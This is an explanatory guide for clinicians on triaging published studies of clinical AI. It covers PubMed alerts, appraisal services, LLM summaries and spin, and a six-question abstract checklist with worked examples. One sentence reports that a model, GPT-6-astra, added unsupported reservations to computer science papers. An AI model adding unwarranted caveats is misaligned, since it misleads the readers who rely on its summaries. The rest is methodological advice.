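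Few primary care patients die or go to hospital within two weeks, so trials that measure these events also have to be very large. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations in which a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference. They also ask what the primary outcome should be for a tool that advises on everything from coughs to high blood pressure, since outcomes for any single disease would not reflect its overall value.

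Those who want more trials argue that without them, harm can go unnoticed. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an analysis of 950 cleared AI devices in which 6% had been recalled, nearly half of those within a year of clearance. Doctors could also gradually lose skill without any recall to reveal the problem. Sánchez describes a study in which the share of colonoscopies without AI where doctors found adenomas fell from 28.4% before their clinics adopted AI to 22.4% afterwards. This before-and-after comparison is weak evidence, but testing the software's accuracy would not have detected such a loss.

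A trial of an old software version is still useful. It shows how clinicians respond to alerts and whether better detection helps patients, and an update is unlikely to change either completely. An update also may not improve everything. The newer version of Transpara gave the top score to more of the cancers found at screening, but to no more of the interval cancers, which screening misses.

Abulibdeh and colleagues propose a middle course in which the evidence builds up in stages:

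- Before clearance, the company tests the device on stored data from varied groups of patients.
- Around the time of clearance, it runs a prospective study of at least 500 patients in routine care, with measures of safety and usability.
- After clearance, it runs a trial at several centres with at least 2,000 patients and outcomes that matter to them.

They would also require companies to plan software updates in advance and monitor performance after release. This lets useful tools reach patients early and still leads to a test of whether they help.

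The proposal's weakness is its fixed numbers. At the rates in MASAI, a trial of 2,000 women would include only three or four interval cancers, and 2,000 patients in the Kenyan clinics would have had about 40 treatment failures. That size would have been too small to answer either trial's question. For a device that affects a common outcome, such as pain after surgery, 2,000 patients might be more than enough.

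It makes more sense to match the evidence required to what could go wrong. Software that replaces a second radiologist or shows a nurse which patients can safely wait should have a randomised trial, because the people relying on it may not notice its mistakes. A tool that drafts a letter for a doctor to correct could reasonably start with a smaller study. If a trial has already shown that a tool helps patients, a silent-mode test against the previous version may be enough after a minor update.

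## How can alerts, search filters and AI summaries reduce the reading?

Few of the AI papers published each month are randomised trials or external validations, so a clinician who sorts them all will spend most of the time on other kinds of study. Journals and appraisal services filter out many weak papers before a clinician sees them, and a well-built PubMed alert can filter out more. Chatbots can summarise the remaining papers, but they often repeat an abstract's overstatements.

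### Journals, appraisal services and yearly reviews

General medical journals favour studies that matter to readers in many specialties, and their publishers have set up other outlets for AI. *The Lancet Digital Health* launched in 2019 and *NEJM AI* in 2024. BMJ Group publishes *BMJ Digital Health & AI*, and the JAMA Network collects AI papers from its journals in a channel called JAMA+ AI.

A yearly review gives a rough idea of which journals to follow. *The State of Clinical AI (2026)*, by a network of Stanford and Harvard researchers, covers what they consider the most influential studies of 2025. In an article about the review, Handler names the journal for 13 of these studies. *Nature Medicine* and *NEJM AI* published four each. But influential studies aren't necessarily ready for practice, and two of the four *NEJM AI* papers tested models on reasoning exercises or simulated health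 records.

The review saves a lot of reading, but it comes out only once a year and can't cover every specialty. Handler also reports that newer models have replaced many of the models tested in the studies. Peter Brodeur and Ethan Goh, who help lead the review, ran some of the experiments it covers, so readers should judge those studies for themselves.

Specialty journals are harder to assess because the best evidence is old. In *What do evidence-based secondary journals tell us about the publication* (McKibbon, Wilczynski and Haynes, 2004), staff at McMaster University sorted 60,352 articles published in 170 journals in 2000. Four publications supplied 56.5% of the articles chosen for internists: the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *JAMA*, *The Lancet* and the Cochrane reviews. Only 2.8% of articles in the *American Journal of Gastroenterology* met the standard, partly because much of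 its content was preclinical. AI papers may follow a different pattern, since a test of polyp-detection software in ordinary clinics interests few doctors outside gastroenterology.

Appraisal services read papers before sending them out. Lokker, McKibbon and colleagues (2024), in *The McMaster Health Information Research Unit*, describe how one of them, McMaster PLUS, works:

1. Every night, software searches about 125 journals, and a machine-learning model removes papers that are unlikely to be rigorous and relevant.
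2. Trained staff appraise the remaining papers against fixed criteria, and a clinician with expertise in research methods reviews their assessments.
3. Practising clinicians, from a pool of about 6,000, rate each paper on seven-point scales for relevance and newsworthiness.
4. Papers that score at least 4 on both scales go out through services such as EvidenceAlerts and ACP JournalWise.

In 2000, a diagnostic study met the criteria only if it included people with and without the condition, gave participants both the new test and the reference standard, and interpreted each test without knowing the other's result. Clinicians then removed studies that had preliminary results or tested products that weren't readily available. Similar rules today would exclude most papers on new AI models, which would suit most readers.

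An appraisal service can miss a paper that matters to one hospital. It doesn't search journals outside its list, and its clinician raters may give a low relevance score to a study of a sepsis alert that their own hospitals don't use. Staff at a hospital that uses the alert need to see that study, so they shouldn't depend on an appraisal service alone.

### A PubMed search for cardiology

A saved search can cover those gaps. This one finds AI papers in cardiology that are likely to be randomised trials or external validations:

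```
("Cardiology"[Mesh] OR "Cardiovascular Diseases"[Mesh]
 OR cardiac[tiab] OR cardiolog*[tiab] OR "heart failure"[tiab])
AND
("Artificial Intelligence"[Mesh] OR "artificial intelligence"[tiab]
 OR "machine learning"[tiab] OR "deep learning"[tiab]
 OR "large language model*"[tiab] OR ChatGPT[tiab])
AND
("Randomized Controlled Trial"[pt] OR randomized[tiab]
 OR randomised[tiab] OR "external validation"[tiab]
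 OR "externally validated"[tiab])
```

The three blocks cover the specialty, AI and the study design. A paper has to match at least one term in every block. Readers in other specialties need to change only the specialty block.

The tag [Mesh] searches PubMed's subject headings, [tiab] searches the title and abstract, and [pt] searches the publication type. An asterisk stands for any ending, so cardiolog* finds both "cardiology" and "cardiologist".

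The search uses ordinary words as well as subject headings because some papers in PubMed have no headings and others have unsuitable ones. *Is artificial intelligence for medical professionals serving the patients?*, a protocol for a systematic review, describes this problem in searches for clinical AI. The researchers built their search one block at a time and checked that it found papers they already knew. A clinician can check that a search finds two or three familiar papers before saving it as an alert.

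The design block uses "randomized" and "randomised" instead of random*, which would also find papers that mention random forests, a common machine-learning method. The block leaves out "prospective" because that word also appears in papers that test chatbots on written questions. A reader who wants silent-mode studies can add "silent mode"[tiab] and "silent trial"[tiab].

To save the search as an alert:

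1. Sign in to PubMed with a free NCBI account and run the search.
2. Click "Create alert" below the search box and give the alert a name.
3. Choose how often to receive it. Weekly or monthly is enough for most readers.
4. Choose the abstract format, so that the email contains what triage requires.

The search will miss AI papers that don't use the usual terms. For example, the title of the 2021 Michigan study of Epic's software calls it a "proprietary sepsis prediction model" and doesn't mention AI. Clinicians should set up a separate alert for each AI product their hospital uses, using the product's name and no design block. These alerts will return few papers, and most will be worth a look.

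### Have researchers tested these filters?

Researchers test a search filter much as they would a diagnostic test. In *Search Filters for Finding Prognostic and Diagnostic Prediction Studies in Medline*, the researchers went through every article that six general medical journals published in 2008 and picked out the prediction studies by hand. They could then count how many of these studies each filter found and how many other articles it wrongly included.

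Few filters for AI papers have been tested this way. The InterTASC Information Specialists' SubGroup, which catalogues search filters, lists one that its developers validated, a 2025 filter for AI medical devices from the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). It runs on Ovid, a subscription search platform, so a PubMed user would have to translate it, and the translation might perform differently. The catalogue lists no independent reviews of how well AI filters perform.

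Librarians have also published longer lists of search terms, including *Filters to Retrieve Studies Related to Artificial Intelligence* and *Filters to Retrieve Studies Related to Generative AI*. Both are labelled as not validated. They are useful for ideas, but a longer list also brings in more irrelevant papers. For example, "decision tree" appears in many studies without AI, and "Claude", "Falcon" and "Bloom" all have other meanings. Readers who don't want to write a search can use the ready-made PubMed searches in University of Toronto Libraries' *Artificial Intelligence and Healthcare*.

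Design filters have a longer record of testing. *Development and Validation of Filters for the Retrieval of Studies* (2011) compares several. A sensitive filter for treatment studies and one for diagnostic studies each found 99% of the relevant papers, but 9.9% of the treatment filter's results were relevant, compared with only 1.1% of the diagnostic filter's. This is partly because PubMed has a publication type for randomised trials and had none for studies of diagnostic accuracy. Clinicians who follow AI image readers, which researchers mostly test in accuracy studies, can therefore expect more irrelevant results than those who follow trials.

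### Number needed to read

The number needed to read is how many papers someone has to look at to find a useful one. Suppose the cardiology alert sends 40 abstracts a month and five are worth saving or reading in full. The number needed to read is 40 ÷ 5, or 8. At one minute per abstract, finding each useful paper takes eight minutes.

The same figures give a precision of 12.5% (5 ÷ 40). Precision is the positive predictive value of a search, and the number needed to read is 1 divided by precision.

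A lower number needed to read isn't always better. If the reader dropped external validations from the search, the alert might send 12 abstracts, three of them useful. The number needed to read would fall from 8 to 4, but the reader would miss two of the five useful papers without knowing it.

Machine-learning classifiers are meant to reduce the number of papers someone must read to find a good one, without losing good papers. Lokker, Abdelkader and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting efficiency in a clinical literature surveillance system with LightGBM*, trained one on the titles and abstracts of papers that McMaster's staff had already appraised. They set it to keep 99% of the good papers, then tested it on 5,253 new ones. It rejected 46%, and staff had to read an average of 3.68 of the rest to find one that met their criteria. They report 4.63 for keyword searching alone. That comparison probably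 understates the benefit, because rejecting 46% of the papers while keeping nearly all the good ones should almost halve the number needed to read. The 4.63 may come from a different set of papers.

DynaMed, a clinical reference service, uses a similar classifier for topics with few published papers. Kavanagh, Navarro-Ruan and colleagues report in *A Machine Learning–Powered Literature Surveillance Approach to Identify High-Quality Studies From PubMed* that the classifier ranked 91,009 papers, and that experts screened the top 8,406 and used 576.

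| Papers | What counts as worth having | Number needed to read |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20 clinical journals in 2000 (McKibbon and colleagues) | Sound methods and clinical relevance | 13 to 14 |
| Sensitive filter for treatment studies | A relevant treatment study | 10 |
| Sensitive filter for diagnostic studies | A relevant diagnostic study | 91 |
| DynaMed's top-ranked papers (Kavanagh and colleagues) | Used to update a topic | About 15 |
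| McMaster's journals, after the classifier (Lokker and colleagues) | Met appraisal criteria | 3.68 |

The rows aren't directly comparable because each team defined a useful paper differently. The McMaster and DynaMed figures also describe the work of their staff. The figure for subscribers is lower because they see only the papers that passed.

None of these figures is specific to AI, but the review of 296,499 articles on AI models allows a rough estimate. Only about one in 580 of those articles reported testing a decision-support model in a real clinical setting, compared with one in 12 of the articles on models meant to support clinical decisions. Most of the reduction in reading therefore comes from removing papers that have nothing to do with clinical decisions.

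The order of search results matters too. In DynaMed's test, the first paper that the experts chose was typically second on the classifier's list, ninth when PubMed sorted by date and 20th when it sorted by "best match". Doctors in the Dutch hospital study rarely looked beyond the first ten titles, so many of them would have missed a paper in 20th place.

### Do AI summaries repeat spin?

A chatbot can summarise an abstract in seconds, but it may repeat the abstract's spin. Yun and colleagues tested 22 LLMs on 30 pairs of cancer abstracts from the SPIIN trial, with one version in each pair containing spin and the other not. When asked whether an abstract contained spin, the models were right 67% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was right 97% of the time. Some gave the same answer for every abstract. Models trained specifically on biomedical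 text did no better than general ones.

Yun and colleagues also asked each model how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, on a scale from 0 to 10. Spin raised the models' ratings by an average of 3.38 points, compared with 0.71 for the clinicians in SPIIN. It swayed all 22 models more than it swayed the clinicians, including the models that were good at detecting spin.

Part of this gap may be reasonable, because the two versions often contained different facts. One abstract with spin described an addition to colposcopy (an examination of the cervix) and reported a significant gain in women with mildly abnormal results. The version without spin gave the result for all the women, which was not significant. GPT-4o Mini rated the benefit 7 for the first version and 3 for the second. If an abstract gives only the favourable result, neither a model nor a person can correct for the missing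 one.

Asking the models whether an abstract contained spin before they rated the treatment reduced the average difference from 3.38 to 1.14 points. GPT-4o Mini's ratings for the colposcopy abstracts fell to 4 and 2.

Spin also remained when the models rewrote the abstracts in plain language. Three LLMs then rated the treatments from these summaries, and their ratings were 2.5 to 4.3 points higher, on average, when the original abstract had spin. No people rated the summaries, so the effect on human readers is unknown.

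The results were weaker on 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research. The models detected spin with an average accuracy of 60%, and spin raised their ratings of benefit by about two points. GPT-4o wrote the spin-free versions for this test and may have removed less spin than a human editor would.

### Why a chatbot needs the whole abstract

*Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* (Windisch, 2026) tested how well three OpenAI models could identify whether 250 cancer trials had met their primary outcome. The best model, o1, was right for 97% of trials when given the title and whole abstract, and for 92% when given only the conclusion.

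Using the conclusion alone, o1 classified ten trials as successful even though they had failed on their primary outcome. In six of them, the conclusion left out the primary outcome. One reported an improvement only in a subgroup, and another did not distinguish primary from secondary outcomes. In the other two, the conclusion correctly named the better treatment, but o1 misclassified the trial because it did not identify that treatment as the control.

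Readers can use this method without a chatbot by checking whether the conclusion reports the primary outcome's result. If it doesn't, they should find that result in the results before believing the paper's other claims. The method may work less well on AI papers, since Windisch included only two-group trials with one primary outcome, all from seven leading journals.

### Can an LLM check what a paper reports?

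LLMs can also check a full paper against a reporting guideline. In *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) had six models judge 41 trials of medical AI on 11 CONSORT-AI items. The best model, a version of GPT-4, agreed with the verdicts in a published review 86.5% of the time. When Luo and colleagues rated the trials themselves, they also disagreed with some of the review's verdicts (a kappa of 0.65, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

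The models did well on the AI's intended use and its output, which authors usually report clearly. They did poorly on the rules for which data the AI could accept (average agreement was only 48.8%), the version of the AI, and the analysis of its errors. Many trial reports leave those details out, so a chatbot's statement that a paper includes them is worth checking.

Luo and colleagues found no invented quotations in the best model's answers, but a genuine quotation can still fail to answer the question. In 29 of the 41 trials, the model supported at least one answer with a different passage from the one the researchers had chosen.

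All the models in these three studies date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones probably detect spin better. Better detection may not be enough, since even the models that detected spin well in Yun and colleagues' study were swayed by it. Newer models can also be too skeptical, as GPT-6-astra was when it added unsupported reservations to computer science papers.

### Clinical search tools or general chatbots?

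Many doctors now put their questions to OpenEvidence or UpToDate Expert AI, which are AI tools made for clinicians. Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, compared both with general LLMs. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in 2026, with newer models. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* gives some of the scores:

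| | Licensing exam questions | Open-ended medical conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Best general model | 97.4% (Gemini) | 88.0% (GPT) |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6% |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3% |

The general models also did better on questions from practising physicians.

According to a news article in JMIR, a panel of three AI models assessed the answers to the exam questions and conversations. Peer reviewers objected that general models may have seen the benchmark answers in training, which could bias the comparison in their favour. The conversations also came from HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI developed, and OpenAI's model scored highest on it. OpenEvidence alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest and serious flaws in the methods, and JMIR reports that the company asked the journal that published the paper to retract it.

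Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran a blinded evaluation using 620 questions that physicians in 30 specialties had sent to OpenEvidence (*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*). According to *OpenEvidence vs ChatGPT and the Frontier Models*, a blog post by the vendor iatroX, physicians from matching specialties graded the answers, and OpenEvidence did best on every measure. These questions are closer to practice than an exam, but they came from physicians who had already chosen OpenEvidence, perhaps because it handles that kind of question well.

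The dispute matters less for triage than for looking up a treatment, because both studies tested the tools' answers to medical questions and neither compared how faithfully they summarise new papers.

An AI summary also depends on which papers the tool uses. PubMed.ai, for example, bases its summary on the 20 most recent papers that match the question, so it can leave out an older randomised trial and include 20 weaker studies instead. According to UBC Wiki, the site could be mistaken for one from the National Library of Medicine, which runs PubMed.

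### A prompt for one abstract

A clinician who wants help with a particular paper can paste the title and the whole abstract into a chatbot with these instructions:

> Answer from this abstract only. After each answer, copy the words that support it. If the abstract doesn't give the information, write "not stated".
>
> 1. What is the study design, and did anyone use the AI in patient care?
> 2. What data was the AI tested on? Give the source, the number of patients and the number with the outcome.
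> 3. What was the primary outcome, and what was its result, with the confidence interval?
> 4. Does the conclusion claim anything that answers 1 to 3 do not support?

The prompt puts the facts before the conclusion because the models in Yun and colleagues' study were swayed less by spin when they had to look for it first. The copied words make the answers quick to check. Nobody has measured how well this prompt works, so it is best to try it first on a few papers the reader already knows well.

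The reader still has to do some checks by hand. They should find each copied number in the abstract and confirm that it belongs to the primary outcome, because a favourable secondary result is easy to mistake for the main one. They should also check what was randomised, because it may not have been patients. For a trial, they also have to compare the primary outcome with the registry entry, which a chatbot can't do from the abstract alone.

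"Not stated" also needs checking, since the chatbot may have overlooked a number. If the abstract omits the source of the test data, asking the chatbot again won't help, and a confident second answer is probably a guess.

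## How does triage of a new paper go, step by step?

Alerts and filters reduce the number of abstracts, but a clinician still has to decide what to do with each one left. Several groups have published questions for judging AI papers. Answering many of them requires the full paper, so a reader with only the abstract needs a shorter list.

### Published questions for AI papers

*How to Read Articles That Use Machine Learning*, a 2019 *JAMA* guide by Liu, Chen and colleagues, sets out the same three steps for AI as for any other diagnostic tool. Researchers should derive the tool from data, validate it on other patients and then show that using it has a clinical effect, ideally in a randomised trial. The Ottawa ankle rules, which help doctors decide whether an injured ankle needs an X-ray, have been through all three steps.

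The guide takes its main questions from a 1994 *JAMA* guide to diagnostic tests and adds some for machine learning. One added question, which is easy to apply to an abstract, is whether an experienced expert with plenty of time could match the claimed accuracy. If not, the result needs close scrutiny.

This check works best when experts supplied the correct answers, because a model that learns from experts has no obvious way to surpass the most careful of them. It works less well when the correct answers are facts that don't depend on an expert's interpretation. One model identified patients' sex from retinal photographs with an AUC of 0.97, although nobody had reported clear differences between men's and women's retinas. Independent researchers then confirmed the result in another population.

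In the guide's worked example, the chief medical officer of a health system wants AI to screen for diabetic eye disease and finds a model trained on 128,175 images from India and the United States. On a separate set of images from France, the model had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 99% at one of its thresholds. Liu, Chen and colleagues still advise the officer not to conclude that the model will change how patients are managed, because nobody had validated it in a population like the officer's own. All four worked at Google, and one had also co-authored the study they were judging, which makes their caution more convincing.

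Newer lists are mostly short. A 2025 guide in *BMJ Medicine* suggests ten preliminary questions for papers on AI decision support. *Preliminary appraisal of machine learning–based prediction models* proposes five, for both submitted and published papers. *ABC'S of AI* (2026) arranges its advice under the letters A to G, ending with a "gut check". *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) has seven questions, including two that researchers rarely address: what happens when the model is wrong, and who is accountable when it fails.

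The table shows how fully a reader can usually answer ten of the published questions from an abstract. The first five come from the *JAMA* guide and the last five from *From Algorithm to Bedside*.

| Question | Can an abstract answer it? |
|---|---|
| Did the patients resemble those who would get the test in practice? | Partly: the setting, but seldom the exclusions |
| Was there a completely independent validation set? | Usually |
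| Was there an independent, blind comparison with a reference standard? | Partly: the standard, but seldom the blinding |
| Did the test result influence who got the reference standard? | Seldom |
| Could someone else repeat the test from the description? | No |
| What decision does the tool change? | Sometimes, though the reader often has to infer it |
| What did the model predict, and how was that defined? | Partly: the outcome, but seldom its full definition |
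| What is the comparator? | Usually |
| What happens when the model is wrong? | Partly: the number of errors, but seldom their consequences |
| Who is accountable when it fails? | No, and the full paper seldom can either |

A detail left out of an abstract can change the result considerably. Liu, Chen and colleagues describe a retina model whose error (1 minus the AUC) was 6.6% when measured against the majority vote of three specialists, but 4.6% when measured against grades that three specialists agreed on after discussing each image. If the abstract mentioned only "grading by three retina specialists", a reader couldn't tell which method was used.

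### Six questions for an abstract

The following procedure is a new synthesis of these lists, limited to what an abstract can usually answer. It is not a published instrument.

1. **Does it concern a patient and a decision I meet?** The reader should be able to finish the sentence "If the AI flags this patient, I will…". *From Algorithm to Bedside* rejects "predicts deterioration" as a purpose because it leaves open whether staff should reassess the patient, order a test or call intensive care.
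2. **What is the design?** The cue words in the title and methods usually settle this. A trial that randomised doctors to work on written cases counts as a vignette study.
3. **Was the AI tested on patients from elsewhere?** A random share of the developers' own records doesn't count. An off-the-shelf LLM has no home hospital, so for LLMs the question is whether the researchers used real patients at all.
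4. **What was it compared with, and on what outcome?** The comparator should be what the reader's patients would otherwise get. The outcome should be one that would change what the reader does.
5. **Are the main figures given with intervals and event counts?** Either one lets the reader judge roughly how precise the result is.
6. **Does the conclusion follow from the main result?** It helps to read the results first and write a one-line conclusion before looking at the authors' own.

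The order saves time because most papers go no further than question 1 or 2. For example, most LLM studies use exam questions or written cases, so question 2 keeps them off the reading list.

### From the answers to a decision

| What the abstract shows | Decision |
|---|---|
| No decision that the reader makes | Skip |
| Exam questions | Skip |
| Written cases, or internal validation only | Save if the reader would want the tool should later studies succeed; otherwise skip |
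| External validation or silent mode | Save if the accuracy would be good enough to act on; otherwise skip |
| Use in patient care without randomisation | Save |
| Randomised trial in patient care with a fair comparator and a relevant outcome | Read in full, whatever the result |
| Any other randomised trial in patient care | Save |

If the reader's department is thinking of buying the tool, every paper marked "save" moves to "read in full". This applies whatever the paper's result, because a trial that finds no benefit can prevent a bad purchase.

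Question 5 changes the decision only when a paper would have been a save and its abstract gives neither an interval nor the number of patients with the outcome. That paper becomes a skip. The decision on a randomised trial doesn't change, because its full paper should contain the numbers.

The answer to question 6 never changes the decision, because a conclusion can be overstated or modest whatever the quality of the study. If the answer is no, the reader should ignore the conclusion and judge the paper on its main result.

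Any study of an AI tool that the reader's hospital uses is worth reading in full, whatever its design. So is any report that an AI tool has harmed, or could seriously harm, patients like the reader's own.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, shows why harm needs its own rule. Most clinicians could skip it under the table because it is a vignette study. But ChatGPT Health, a consumer product that had already reached millions of users, recommended less urgent care than needed in 52% of the emergencies tested, including diabetic ketoacidosis. Clinicians whose patients may ask a chatbot whether to come in should know about this result.

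The abstract also needs careful reading. It gives 48% for emergencies in a sentence about failures, but this is probably the share of emergencies that the system got right, since 48 and 52 add up to 100. The 960 responses came from only 60 written cases, each run under 16 conditions, so a few difficult cases could account for much of the 52%. A reader can check this in the study's supplement, which breaks down the errors by emergency scenario.

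### Two external validations

The full title of *An artificial intelligence model to detect abnormal ejection fraction* (2026) includes the phrase "from non-contrast chest computed tomography". Ejection fraction is the share of blood the heart's left ventricle pumps out with each beat. Doctors normally measure it with an echocardiogram, so the decision is whether to order one for a patient who had a chest CT for another reason. A cardiologist can answer question 1 from the title alone. The word "detect" suggests a study of accuracy, but the title doesn't show where the test patients came from.

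The researchers tested the model on 8,110 pairs of scans and echocardiograms from another institution, of which 1,415 (17%) showed an abnormal ejection fraction. The AUC was 0.762 (95% confidence interval 0.753 to 0.771). These figures are good answers to questions 3 and 5. The model ranks patients moderately well, and the study was large enough to make that estimate precise. A cardiologist could reasonably save the paper, because the model would flag patients from a scan they have already had, with no extra test.

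Other figures in the full paper look better than they are:

- The F1 score was 0.812. With 17% of pairs abnormal and an AUC of 0.762, the F1 for finding abnormal hearts should be closer to 0.45. The published figure is probably an average over normal and abnormal hearts, weighted towards the normal ones. Calling every heart normal would score about 0.75 on that measure.
- The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted risk and what was found, was 0.117. Lower is better, and giving every patient the same 17% risk would score 0.144. The researchers take their figure as a sign that calibration held up, but the Brier score combines calibration with ranking and can't show calibration on its own.
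- The AUC was higher in men than in women, but even in men it was only 0.758. In the best age group, patients aged 65 and over, it was 0.752. If a model does worse within every group than it does overall, some of its overall AUC comes from ranking one group above another, such as older patients above younger ones. The differences here are small, but a doctor already knows a patient's age and sex.

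None of this would change the decision to save the paper. It does lower what a cardiologist should expect from the next study.

*Early Machine Learning-Based Identification of Hospitalized Patients at Low Risk*, a second external validation, is a better test of question 6. Its model uses data available within six hours of admission to identify pneumonia patients who are unlikely to need more breathing support or to die. The full title includes "External Validation", so it is enough to answer the first three questions.

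When the researchers tested the model on records from a different health system, its AUC fell from 0.713 to 0.689, while its sensitivity rose from 72.3% to 75.4%. They describe this as "clinically meaningful performance as a rule-out tool". But at that sensitivity, the model would give a low-risk label to about 25 of every 100 patients who later deteriorate or die. Few doctors would rule out danger on that basis, so the result doesn't support the researchers' conclusion. Because the model isn't accurate enough to act on, a clinician whose hospital doesn't use it can skip the paper.

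### An LLM vignette study

In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (2026), Rao, Esmail and colleagues tested 21 LLMs on 29 written cases. *JAMA Network Open* published the study in April with a short summary called Key Points, which many readers will see first. In the Key Points, the researchers report that the models did worst at differential diagnosis (listing the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms) and better at final diagnosis and management. They conclude that current LLMs "cannot yet be relied on for unsupervised patient-facing clinical decision-making".

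The six questions are quick to answer for this paper. The topic is relevant to almost every clinician but not tied to a particular decision. It is a vignette study, and the researchers compared the models only with each other. The Key Points contain no scores and don't name the primary outcome, which HealthDay's *Large Language Models Perform Poorly for Differential Diagnosis* (2026) identifies as a new measure called the PrIME-LLM score. Most clinicians can skip this paper, but one who follows LLMs closely might save it.

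The full paper confirms the design but weakens the conclusion. Rao and colleagues ran the models without web search or optional reasoning settings, so the results don't show the models' best performance. They also had no clinicians work through the cases, and they acknowledge that the study can't show whether the models are better or worse than doctors. Brodeur and colleagues did compare o1 with physicians, and its lead was largest at the earliest stage.

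The scoring was also strict. An answer got full credit only if it included every correct option and no incorrect one, and many models failed more than 80% of the differential diagnosis questions by that standard. Such failures are likely when the list of options is long. A model that judged each of ten options correctly 90% of the time would get all ten right in only about 35% of questions. The gap in average accuracy was real but much less dramatic, with differential diagnosis about 21 percentage points below final diagnosis.

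The PrIME-LLM score also makes the differences between models look larger. To calculate it, Rao and colleagues plotted each model's accuracy in five areas on a five-sided chart and divided the area of the resulting shape by the largest possible area. A model with the same accuracy in all five areas gets the square of that accuracy, so 88% becomes 0.77 and 80% becomes 0.64. The published scores ran from about 0.64 to 0.78, while average accuracy ran from 81% to 90%. Most of the extra spread comes from squaring, and the models rank almost identically on the two measures (a correlation of 0.98).

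Finally, the weakest model is Gemini 1.5 Flash according to the Key Points, but Claude 3.5 Haiku according to a sentence in the results. The error hardly matters to a clinician, since both models are old, but it shows that even a leading journal's summary can contradict the paper.

### Trials with a neutral result

A trial is neutral if it finds no significant difference in its primary outcome. *Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction* (2026) is a good neutral trial to practise on because its abstract is short and unusually frank. The single-centre trial, PRIMA-AI, included 76 people whose transplanted kidneys were working poorly. Half were assigned to usual care. For the other half, the health record also gave doctors an AI estimate of the patient's risk of losing the kidney within a year. The primary outcome was whether patients reported a conversation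 about their treatment options if the kidney failed.

1. A doctor in a transplant clinic meets these patients and has to decide when to raise the subject. Almost everyone else can stop here and skip the paper.
2. The design is a randomised trial in patient care.
3. The abstract doesn't show where the model was developed. This matters less than usual, because the trial tested the model on patients under care.
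4. The comparator is usual care, which is fair. A conversation is not a patient outcome in the strict sense, but it is what the tool was supposed to bring about.
5. The abstract gives counts but no interval. Conversations took place for 14 of 36 patients with the tool and 16 of 40 without it.
6. The conclusion follows. It states that "passive" availability of the estimates did not improve communication, and it doesn't claim that the estimates themselves are useless.

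The transplant doctor should read this paper in full. Calculated roughly from the counts, the missing confidence interval runs from about 23 percentage points fewer conversations with the tool to 21 points more, so this trial of 76 patients can't rule out a large benefit. According to the abstract, user feedback suggested that few people used the tool much, so the main thing to check in the full paper is how often doctors opened the estimate. If they seldom did, the trial tested where the hospital put the estimate more than whether knowing it helps.

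The registration number in the abstract has seven digits, but ClinicalTrials.gov numbers have eight, so a reader who wants to check the planned outcome will have to search the registry by the trial's name.

A larger trial that finds no significant effect can be enough to decide whether to buy a product. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, tested software that moves suspicious chest X-rays to the front of the radiologist's queue. They conclude in the abstract that prioritization had no significant effect on the lung cancer pathway and that hospitals using chest X-ray AI for patients referred by UK primary care should not include it. Few AI abstracts give such direct advice. A radiology department that pays for this feature, or plans to, should read the full paper.

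The advice applies only to reordering the queue. According to UCLH BRC's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays*, a news release from the London hospital research centre that led the trial, the study ran in five NHS trusts and left the rest of the care pathway unchanged. One part of the process became faster, but patients were not diagnosed sooner, perhaps because the longest waits came later. The trial doesn't show whether the same software helps radiologists notice cancers they would otherwise miss.

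A clinician who sorts papers by news headlines can mistake a neutral trial for a positive one. *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) randomised groups of patients in the UK to test a stethoscope designed to detect heart failure, atrial fibrillation and valve disease. The main randomised comparison was neutral. Lumley (2026), a professor of biostatistics, credits the researchers and *The Lancet* with putting that comparison first in the paper, but he criticises the journal for announcing the results under a headline that AI stethoscopes "show promise for improving diagnosis".

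### How the procedure is likely to go wrong

Nobody has tested the six-question procedure on clinicians, so its error rate is unknown. Liu, Chen and colleagues illustrate their own questions with an example but don't test whether readers who use them judge papers better. The 2025 review *Critical Appraisal Tools for Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Studies* calls for better ways to teach these skills.

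The most likely error is skipping a relevant paper at question 1, because readers judge relevance by the decisions they make now. A lung specialist who orders chest scans may see no reason to read about ejection fraction, but if the hospital adds the software to its scanners, that specialist will receive the alarm and have to act on it.

The rule about tools in use can also fail because many clinicians don't know which AI products their hospital uses. Some products are built into the record system and appear only as a coloured score. Clinicians can ask the IT or radiology department for a list of product names.

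Question 5 penalises badly written abstracts, including some that describe good studies. A careful external validation would go from save to skip if its abstract left out the number of cases. This loss is acceptable for a reader sorting forty abstracts, but not for someone choosing a product, whom the rules already require to read the full paper.

Readers may also never return to the papers they save. If they file each paper under the name of the tool it describes, they can find it more easily when a trial of that tool appears.

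The procedure will also lead some readers to papers that aren't worth their time. A hurried reader may mistake another design for a randomised trial or overlook a weak comparator. These errors waste some time but become obvious once the reader opens the paper.

To test the six questions properly, researchers would give two groups of clinicians from one specialty the same 100 abstracts, but give only one group the questions. Colleagues from that specialty would read all 100 papers in full and decide which were worth reading. The researchers could then measure how many worthwhile papers each group skipped, how many poor ones it chose and how long it took to sort them.

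Readers can run a smaller check on themselves by opening 20 randomly chosen papers that they skipped. If they should have read several of them, their answers to question 1 are probably too strict. If they were right to skip all 20, the true share of wrong skips could still be as high as about 15% (3 ÷ 20). Lowering that limit to 5% would take 60 papers without a mistake.
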